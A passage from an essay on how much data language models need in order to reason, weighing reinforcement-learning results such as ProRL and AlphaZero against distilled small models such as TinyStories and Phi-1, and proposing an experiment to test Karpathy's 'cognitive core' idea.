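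So a model can learn something from correct rewards, and may learn more with longer training. *ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. On some of them, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim that reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities. But the starting model had already learned from web text and DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the new ability may combine skills it acquired from them.

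AlphaZero is the better example of reinforcement learning that starts from nothing, and it needed 44 million games to learn chess. Going by these results, improving an existing reasoner can take very little data, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how much data it takes to produce one.

### Small models with large teachers

A small model that learns from text written by a large one raises the same difficulty, except that the large model is the one that was trained on a large amount of text. In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write simple stories with words that a young child would know. Models with fewer than 10 million weights learned from these to write coherent stories. Phi-1, which Microsoft described in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), had 1.3 billion weights and trained on about 7 billion tokens. Most of the tokens were code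 from the web that a model had selected for its educational value, and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest as textbooks and exercises. Phi-1 wrote correct programs for 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard coding test.

Distilled models are good evidence that a small network can hold more skill than ordinary training would give it, because the student performs the task with its own weights, whatever text the teacher was trained on. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not.

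Models trained on a teacher model's output are poor evidence of how little data reasoning needs, because a teacher trained on web text can select the clearest examples, leave out the noise and show each step. A fair count of the student's data would include at least some of the teacher's training text. Karpathy's proposal doesn't depend on that count. He said in 2024 that models had to get larger before they could get smaller, and he told Patel that the core would probably learn from a much better model.

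His proposal depends on the teacher's text being varied enough. He said in the same interview that when a model is asked to think about a book chapter ten times, each answer looks reasonable but all ten are much the same. Training too long on such text makes a model worse, and he described keeping the text varied as an unsolved research problem.

A teacher model passes on facts along with its methods. HRM-Text answers 60.7% of MMLU's questions, where guessing would give 25%, so its training text evidently contained many facts. To test the cognitive core more directly, researchers could have teacher models write the same lessons twice, once about real subjects and once about invented ones that change from page to page. They could then train one small model on each version and test both on questions that come with the necessary facts. If Goedecke and Mowshowitz are right, the model trained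 on invented subjects should reason worse.
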